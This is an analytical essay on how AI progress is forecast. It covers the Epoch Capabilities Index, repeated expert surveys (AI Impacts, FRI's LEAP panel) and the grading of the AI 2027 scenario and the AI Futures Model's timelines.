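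The ECI has sometimes risen with little change in loss. According to the same post's reading of the graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in loss, but Epoch AI scores them at 126 and 153. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a similar example, in which GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Most of that gap comes from later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied open-weight reasoning models and estimated that the ECI rose about half as fast among those with the same loss as among the best of them overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

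It is less clear why the ECI's trend didn't change in early 2026 when the loss trend did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note in which METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that predicts the next token better might gain less from writing out a long chain of reasoning.

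### Are the points on the scale equal?

A common objection to all these trends is that capability has no natural unit. A gain from 130 to 140 on the ECI may not be the same amount of progress as one from 160 to 170, and if it isn't, an apparent acceleration could come from the scale rather than from faster progress.

The three invented models have evenly spaced abilities of 130, 150 and 170. Defining ability instead as e^(0.1C), divided by A's value, gives them abilities of 1, 7.4 and 54.6. If the difficulties are rewritten in the same way, the formula predicts the same score as before for every model on every benchmark. If the models came out a year apart, progress would be steady on the first scale and would accelerate sharply on the second, and no benchmark result could show which scale is right.

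A sudden break is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual curve. Models released just before and just after a break have nearly the same ability, so a smooth change of scale stretches both sides about equally, and a rate that doubles on one scale still doubles on the other. This applies only partly to the 2024 result, because its two slopes come from different parts of the scale, with non-reasoning records running from 126 to 138 and reasoning records from 137 to 162. If points above 137 are easier to gain, the scale could account for some of the difference between the slopes. This could happen if hard math benchmarks determine the distances there, since reasoning models are especially good at math.

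Epoch AI found that other measures sped up at the same time, which is some evidence against this. But the time horizon is also based mainly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so the same distortion could affect both.

Epoch AI acknowledges that an ECI value is "an abstract number" and converts it into expected scores on particular benchmarks. A forecaster can then predict when a model will reach 80% on a given test, and that prediction means the same thing whatever scale the index uses. The forecaster still has to choose a curve to extrapolate, and a trend that is straight on one scale can be exponential on another. The best reason to extrapolate a straight line on the ECI is that this has predicted later scores fairly well.

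The trend line's failure would be hardest to notice if progress sped up gradually. Epoch AI says its original method for detecting accelerations looked for a single breakpoint, but real accelerations might be more continuous. Gradual accelerations are also the kind that a change of scale can create or remove.

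## Expert surveys repeated over time

A survey asks people directly when AI will be able to do something, so it can cover milestones that no benchmark measures, such as the automation of every job. But a small change in the wording or in the group of respondents can move the answer by decades. Repeating a question at least keeps the wording constant, which makes it easier to see whether expectations have changed.

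### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts and its collaborators first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded. The 2022 round also drew on two venues, and the 2023 round drew on six. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the third round as a rerun of the first two with almost identical questions. AI Impacts wanted comparable answers and did not present the rerun as a correction for earlier forecasts.

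Two of the questions concern AI that can do everything people do. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor means that, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption. The table gives the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of each.

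| Round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The forecast date for automating every occupation should then be no later than the date for automating every task, but in 2023 it was 69 years later.

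The lead-up to the occupations question may explain part of the gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 774 people who answered it in 2023 first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

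AI Impacts also asks for dates in two ways. With fixed-probability wording, respondents give the number of years until there is a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of the milestone, and with fixed-year wording, they give the chance that it will happen within a set number of years. In 2016, the fixed-probability wording produced a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, but the fixed-year wording produced a median chance of only 30% within 40 years. Fixed-year wording also led to later forecasts for most of the other milestones.

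AI Impacts gets a single date by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves across both question wordings. The 2047 date in the table therefore combines two sets of answers that disagree.

Changes between survey rounds should be more reliable than the dates themselves, since any effect of the questions' wording is probably similar each time. From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for AI doing every task hardly moved, while the date for automating every occupation moved 26 years later. Over the next fourteen months, in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date for every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. The early end of the forecasts changed much less. In 2016 researchers gave a 10% chance of automating every occupation by 2036, and in 2023 they gave the same chance by 2037.

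The change between 2022 and 2023 could be partly due to who was surveyed, because researchers at the four added venues might already have expected faster progress in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* can't fully rule this out, since most of its respondents had not taken part before.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which a small group of people from the 2016 survey answered again. Their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small to distinguish that shift from chance. Researchers contacted for the first time gave 2060, for a slightly looser definition. Comparing only these new respondents with those of 2016 would have suggested little change.

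AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024, with over 1,000 researchers. In July 2025, Katja Grace replied to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results should be out soon, but AI Impacts seems to have posted the report only in September 2026. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054.

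### A panel of the same people

FRI began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey the same people every month for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, list five problems with earlier surveys that they wanted to reduce:

- Samples were narrow, and the people who responded may have differed from those who didn't.
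- Surveys conducted once couldn't track changes of view.
- Vague questions made forecasts hard to grade.
- Long-term forecasts took too long to check.
- Respondents had little time and no financial reason to be accurate.

A tendency to expect too little progress isn't on the list, though FRI has since reported that its panel has one.

The first three surveys, or waves, included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. FRI also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most earlier surveys of AI experts had covered only authors at leading AI conferences.

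Recruiting prominent people is hard. Only 280 (7%) of the roughly 4,000 experts on FRI's lists completed a survey, and the rest of the 339 respondents came mostly through referrals. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of the population FRI had set out to represent. Employees of top AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of that population. FRI corrects for such differences by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, and doing so barely changed the main results. But weighting can't correct for traits FRI didn't measure, and the lab employees who agreed to join may think differently from those who ignored the invitation.

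Each wave has five or six questions. Respondents see background information and past data, and for most quantities they give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. FRI uses these percentiles to separate each expert's uncertainty from disagreement among experts. Across the first three waves, uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the total variation.

Experts receive about $167 per survey, and FRI adds prizes for accuracy, which it calculates with proper scoring rules. AI Impacts' payments did not depend on accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Respondents also explain their forecasts in writing, and FRI awards prizes for the best explanations.

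Some questions in the first waves resolved at the end of 2025, and others run to 2040. FRI hopes to learn whether people who are accurate in the short run have different long-run views than others. It planned to start repeating old questions in the second year but began slightly early, in April 2026.

FRI's 2022 tournament was a single event, so it did not record how participants reacted to ChatGPT. LEAP can record such reactions. The tournament also rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, according to FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

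If half the respondents to a survey expect human-level AI in 2040 and the other half in 2080, the average is 2060. If a second survey has three respondents from the first group for every one from the second, the average falls to 2050 although nobody has changed their mind. When the same people answer both surveys, the average can fall only if some of them give an earlier date.

A panel has its own problems. People drop out, and those who stay may be unusually interested in AI. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but only by 4% between the second and third. Members also see each other's forecasts when FRI publishes the results. After a few years of monthly practice, their views may no longer represent those of experts who never joined.

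### The three-scenario question

In the first wave, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, surpasses any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer on its own. FRI initially reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) first objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Respondents could not choose a scenario in which AI hardly improves. Bouchard worried that this would anchor them by making a lot of progress seem like the minimum.

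Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, replied that FRI had asked which scenario would match reality best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panelists had said that the slow scenario had already happened. Murphy agreed that FRI should have included the words "best matching" when presenting the results.

Bouchard cited the gap between AI Impacts' two dates as evidence that wording can matter a great deal. Murphy didn't dispute this but thought people could reasonably deny that automating all tasks is the same as automating all occupations. Determining how much the choice of scenarios affected LEAP's answers would require testing another version of the question on similar people.

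A more serious objection was that the 23% was a forecast of a vote share, not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, for example, may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning. FRI had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. No outside source can determine which scenario the world most resembles, so the panel's vote gives FRI a result to score forecasts against.

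Two panelists could both answer 23% for rapid progress for different reasons. The first thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every panelist picks that scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. The second is certain that 23% of panelists will call progress rapid however fast it is. Only the first gives a rapid scenario a 23% chance. Even she might have answered 0% if she thought the question asked for the most likely vote share instead of the average.

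Bouchard credits another critic, titotal, with persuading FRI that this was an error. By early December 2025, FRI had changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The underlying data were the same, but the result could no longer serve as an estimate of how likely rapid progress was. (Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, later complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that another of FRI's summaries had lost the nuance of the full report.)

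FRI has since used the scenarios as conditions for other forecasts. In FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. These answers are real probabilities, but they still depend on what "slow" means, and the slow scenario can be behind actual progress in one field and ahead of it in another. In that scenario, AI "rarely" finds new solutions to difficult problems, yet Todd reports that by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. The scenario also includes household robots, which Bouchard noted that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect until mid-2032.

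### Early checks on LEAP's accuracy

The first outcomes suggest that the panel has expected too little progress. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, compared several of its forecasts with what happened. The table combines his comparisons with those published by FRI.

| Question | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
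| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% (experts) | at least 33% |
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Share of US work that AI assists, end of 2025 | about 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

These questions are not a random sample, because Todd chose which ones to discuss and because fast progress is easier to judge before a deadline than slow progress. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

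Experts most clearly underestimated progress on FrontierMath. In the first wave, only 23% of them had a median forecast of at least 90% for the end of 2030, but the best score passed 90% more than four years before that date.

LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), the set of difficult programming problems, gives weaker evidence than its percentages suggest. When GPT-5.2 reached the median expert's 2030 forecast soon after the December 2025 survey, FRI concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best earlier models had each solved one and together had solved three different problems.

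With only 15 problems, each is worth almost 7 points. A model that could solve a third of all such problems would often score 12 points higher or lower by luck. The forecast of 14% was still too low, because the question is about the highest score any model gets, including by luck. Todd gives an even higher best score, 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems. But GPT-5.2's result alone is weak evidence of how much AI had improved at programming.

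The work question again shows the problem of an outdated starting value. FRI told panelists that AI assisted about 2% of US work hours in late 2024, and most of them expected roughly twice that a year later. A newer version of the paper behind that figure gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the panelists had seen 4.1% and again expected it to double, their forecast would have been too high instead of too low. The actual 5.7% is also within the range for the starting value, so this miss isn't good evidence of any bias.

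Panelists had a well-known trend to follow for the time horizon. FRI's eighth wave began in April 2026 with a starting value of 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3 hours from the public, 3.4 from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. In May, METR's result for the Mythos preview was already 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would have required a doubling about every seven months, METR's original rate. The newer rate, a doubling every 4.3 months, would have given 5.8 hours. Todd had predicted 6 hours and in October considered that prediction on track.

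The experts also gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. The two medians imply that after 2026 the horizon would double about once every two and a half to three years. The median answer to each question can come from a different person, so perhaps no single expert believed this, but the panel as a whole clearly expected the trend to slow sharply. The superforecasters' date for an eight-hour horizon was 2028, and the public's was 2037. If the horizon had kept doubling every 4.3 months after May, it would have reached eight hours in November 2026.

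Monthly surveys give forecasters the chance to learn from their errors. But in one case, four months after the panel's miss on LiveCodeBench Pro and well after FRI had published the underestimates from its 2022 tournament, the median panelist still expected less progress than a simple trend extrapolation implied.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving in 2000. Only one had been solved when LEAP's second wave ran in August and September 2025. FRI asked how likely AI was to solve one, or substantially assist in solving one, by each of three dates. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. According to Todd, AI had already solved another in September, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

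FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median probabilities as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If all three questions resolve yes, the Brier scores will be 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.54. That is more than twice the score for always answering 50%, but the three scores aren't independent, because an event that happens by 2027 also resolves the two later questions yes.

The median date shows the size of the error better. If the experts' probability rises evenly between 2030 and 2040, it passes 50% around 2038, about 12 years after the actual proofs. The AI Impacts respondents of December 2024 had expected such a result in 2054, about 16 years later still. The difference may come from the sample or the question, since FRI also counted substantial assistance. Experts may also have changed their minds after AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical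 Olympiad in July 2025, between the two surveys. Nobody can separate these explanations, because the surveys had different respondents and different questions.

The panel's explanations show which arguments failed. Experts with low forecasts often argued from the historical rate of one Millennium problem solved in 25 years, or believed that current AI couldn't produce deep new concepts. Those with high forecasts pointed to the Olympiad results, progress on FrontierMath, and a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem. Todd, who gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

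Some panelists gave low numbers because they thought the Clay Institute's rules made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. The institute waits at least two years after a solution appears before it awards the prize, and for the one problem it had settled, the wait was over seven years. If the ruling depended on the prize, the 2027 question would resolve no despite the proofs, and the average Brier score would be 0.27 if the other two resolved yes. The 10% forecast would then look excellent, although many of the people behind it had been wrong about AI and right only about the rules. Conversely, a low forecast based on the waiting period doesn't show what the forecaster thought AI could do.

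### Changed views between waves 1 and 8

In April and May 2026, FRI repeated a first-wave question about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. The question used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("century"), agriculture at level 9 ("millennium"), and the rise of humans at level 10 ("epoch"). Respondents gave a probability for each level, and FRI used these to calculate the level they expected on average.

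| Group | Wave 1 (summer 2025) | Wave 8 (spring 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The changes for experts and superforecasters are measured among the 264 who completed both waves, so new members can't have caused them. The superforecasters moved twice as far as the experts and closed about half of the gap. Most people moved little, however. Of the participants FRI compared, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level. Comparing only averages would have hidden these opposite movements.

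This small shift isn't necessarily a failure to learn. A panelist could have badly underestimated FrontierMath scores and still have good reasons to think that companies and governments will take decades to put AI to full use. The 264 panelists are only about two-thirds of the experts and superforecasters who took part in the first three waves, and those who left might have changed their views differently.

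In wave 8, FRI asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the year they would agree was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. FRI did not ask this question in wave 1, so these dates don't show whether the panel's expectations have changed.

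The 2050 date also leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional forecasts were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the overall median at around 2057.

AI Impacts' respondents gave 2047 as the date for machines that can do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. That milestone looks harder to reach than FRI's AGI, yet their date is earlier. The LEAP panel may be more cautious than the conference authors AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, or the requirement that a majority of panelists agree may add some years. LEAP would have to ask the same people the same question again to show whether the AI results of 2026 have changed its panel's dates.

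## Scenarios and simulation models that are graded and rerun

Readers can't tell from the LEAP panel's median date of 2050 for AGI what the world should look like in 2027 or 2030 if that date is right. A dated scenario describes those years, so they can start checking it within months.

### What a dated scenario adds

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a scenario that begins in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants and reaches superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by the end of 2027. It gives dates and figures for revenue, computing power, benchmark scores and the speed of AI research, and describes events such as China's government taking over its AI industry.

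The authors wanted to be concrete because claims about the future are often too vague to check. They list "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the scenario, and they do not present it as a correction for earlier underestimates.

The forecasters wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. Later events therefore depend on earlier ones. In the story, AI companies earn more, buy more chips and automate more of their research, which makes the next models arrive sooner. If an early prediction turns out to be wrong, readers have a reason to doubt the later ones. A forecast that only gives a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2027 contains no comparable predictions to check in 2025.

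The drawback is that every added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario contained ten independent claims, each 80% likely, the chance of all ten coming true would be only about 11%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland estimated that the specific goals the AIs end up with had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. Any other specific goal would also have been unlikely.

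*AI 2027* also depicted faster progress than its authors expected on balance. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. The median is later because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. This complicates grading, since progress somewhat slower than the scenario may match the authors' actual forecasts better than progress that keeps pace with it.

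### Grading by pace

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) treats the scenario as a forecasting method of its own. The forecaster writes a detailed trajectory and later checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast events are moving along it and adjusts the remaining dates.

They express the result as a pace, where 1x means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5x means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion that June, but OpenAI reached that value in October. On the simplest calculation, two months of growth in the scenario took six months in reality, a pace of about 0.33x.

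The table shows some of the predictions. The figure for China comes from the second round of grading, in August 2026.

| Prediction | In the scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Top US company's lead over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
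| China's lag behind the best US models | about 6 months | about 7 months |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%, averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less informative than direct signs of capability. Their argument is reasonable, but the choice of method changes the estimate by 10 to 20 points.

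*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, found in September 2025 that reality was only about a month behind the scenario. About six months had passed since publication, so reality had covered about five months of the scenario in six. That is a pace of 83%, which is within the range of the authors' own averages, even though a one-month lag seems much more favorable at first.

By August 2026 the authors' estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Faster progress was probably only part of the reason, because they had also removed some old predictions from the calculation. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, and compute predictions for late 2025. Compute had been mostly on pace, so removing those predictions may have lowered the estimate.

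Stretching the scenario's calendar turns a pace into a date. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, the same progress takes 28 months and ends in August 2027. At 60%, it takes 35 months and ends in March 2028. The method assumes a constant pace, although the authors expect growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow. The February estimate for the period from full coding automation to superintelligence was late 2027 to mid-2029 before adjusting for those slowdowns, and mid-2028 to mid-2030 after.

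### Which predictions failed

The best SWE-bench score rose by 2.5 points from 72%, compared with 13 points in the scenario. Respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey also overestimated the score, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%.

In February, uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, was also well behind the forecast in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project attributed this mainly to its starting value. *AI 2027* came out before METR released an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The project later estimated that uplift in late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. Uplift did grow during the year, but nobody had measured its level well.

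As of August 2026, the forecasters' biggest error was about how much attention the public pays to AI. They had tied the prediction to a survey, which showed no increase. They suspect the survey was a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters can say this about almost any miss, which is a good reason to choose the measure in advance.

The scenario's section on mid-2026, titled "China Wakes Up", describes the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects and prioritizing the acquisition of compute. The authors think they would have heard if this had happened. They also doubt that any real company has secured itself against organized criminals and insiders, as their fictional US company has. But they consider the early 2026 section on coding automation very accurate.

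Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario has a similar record. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that reason in written notes and the size of training runs, but that its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions mostly did not. Technical quantities often follow smooth trends that forecasters can extend, but a government's decision to take over an industry does not. A pace multiplier also handles such decisions poorly, because they may come late or never.

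Some quantities can also look on schedule until shortly before they fall behind. In February 2026, METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates. That run reaches a horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours in May, and doubling every 4.3 months would bring that to only about ten hours by the end of the year. The run's horizon grows faster and faster, so the gap was hard to foresee from the first year's data.

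The authors had meanwhile published a graph with an incorrect version of this trajectory. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph's line. Anyone who used the graph to check the forecast would have concluded that time horizons were well behind schedule, although they were keeping up with the model.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The scenario follows one possible path, so the AI Futures Project uses a simulation, the AI Futures Model, to get a probability distribution over dates. It first published the model in December 2025 to replace the ones that had accompanied *AI 2027*.

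The central quantity is effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. It rises tenfold if training uses ten times as much compute, or if the software needs only a tenth as much compute to get the same result. The inputs include expected growth in training compute, experiment compute and the number of human researchers, along with estimates of what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

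The feedback from AI research to AI progress works as follows:

1. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. It also gets better at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments that are worth running.
2. The available coding labor, human and AI, combines with the compute for experiments to determine how many experiments a company can run.
3. Better research taste means that the company learns more from each experiment.
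4. What it learns makes its software more efficient, which raises effective compute and starts the cycle again.

The cycle doesn't have to speed up without limit, because new improvements get harder to find and faster programmers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Forecasters mainly disagree about how much this waiting matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares estimates of how much faster every researcher would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Its own guess is about 5x, and it puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at around 8x. Anthropic publicly estimated that doubling the pace would take an order of magnitude more than the uplift it observed, or about 40x. Two forecasters who agree that AI makes researchers four times as fast can therefore disagree about whether AI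 progress is about to take off.

The model's authors each choose a probability distribution for every uncertain parameter. The computer then runs many simulations with values drawn from those distributions, and the results give a distribution of dates for several milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
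- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The authors then adjust the results for things the model omits. In August 2026, for example, the simulations with co-author Brendan Halstead's parameters gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead considered this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

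### Criticism of the 2025 model and the later dates

The model published with *AI 2027* relied heavily on extrapolating METR's time horizon to the task length an AI would need to handle to replace human programmers. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) objected that the scenario's reputation for rigor rested on this and related models, whose structure had little support.

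One objection was that if each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, today's measured horizon has surprisingly little influence on the forecast. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.3 months and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The trend reaches that level in about 30 months from a one-hour horizon and about 36 months from a one-minute horizon. A starting horizon 60 times shorter therefore delays the forecast date by only six months, compared with 25 months if every doubling took 4.3 months.

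The 10% figure was largely a judgment that the available data could do little to confirm. The model depends heavily on a guess about curvature and very little on the measured horizon, so it gives less independent evidence than readers might assume from its code and appendices.

The AI Futures Project released a corrected version of the model in June 2025. titotal found that it dealt with some of the objections but that most still stood. In August 2026 the project conceded part of the argument, calling the method "serviceable" but listing two "huge weaknesses". One was that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The other was that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will curve upward, which can produce vastly different dates.

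The earlier model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because the model might contain unknown mistakes. Lifland still adjusts the newer model's forecast for this reason, but by less, because the authors have tested that model more thoroughly.

The December 2025 version gave later dates for full coding automation than its predecessor, mainly because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. If an Automated Coder is four years away at the normal pace of research, an average speedup of 1.6 times would bring it in two and a half years, while a speedup of 1.2 times would bring it in three years and four months. The authors also lowered their estimates of how much AI was speeding up research in 2025, which also favored later dates.

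This revision did not last long. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 after new models continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At a steady four-month doubling time, lowering the requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. The requirement is a judgment about what the milestone takes, and measuring time horizons cannot settle it.

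### Coding uplift and revenue as new anchors

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives to time horizon in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* because of the weaknesses they had identified. The alternatives are coding uplift at leading AI companies and the leading company's revenue. Each is an anchor, a measured quantity used to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder will require.

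The authors give uplift the most weight because it is easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon it would have, and because a forecast based on uplift depends less on how the trend curves. But uplift is harder to measure than time horizon.

Revenue is easier to observe but is a less direct measure of coding ability. In the authors' data, it has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. They extended this relationship and guessed how much the leading company would be earning when it got an Automated Coder. Revenue also depends on factors such as profit margins and the share of its compute that a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the authors expected that to slow and used a median of five- to sevenfold for current annual growth.

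They also describe a simple version of the uplift method that anyone can work through by hand. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1x means that AI doesn't help at all, so the remainder measures how much speed AI adds. If U is today's uplift, A is the uplift that an Automated Coder provides and D is the doubling time, the wait is

D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

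Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x for today's uplift, 20x for an Automated Coder and five months for the doubling time. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, these estimates put the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Wait | Arrival |
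|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| An Automated Coder provides 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

All of these alternatives come from the discussion of the evidence. The 32x is the full model's median for the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives. Using it instead of 20x delays the date by less than four months, so the choice of target matters far less than the estimate of today's uplift. An Anthropic staff survey from April 2026 gave 4x, while Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was 1.04x, from a METR study whose results METR thought were biased downward. The arrival dates based on these two values are more than two and a half years apart.

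The evidence for the doubling time is also thin. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, or doubled about every two months. But the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. The doubling time was lengthened to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

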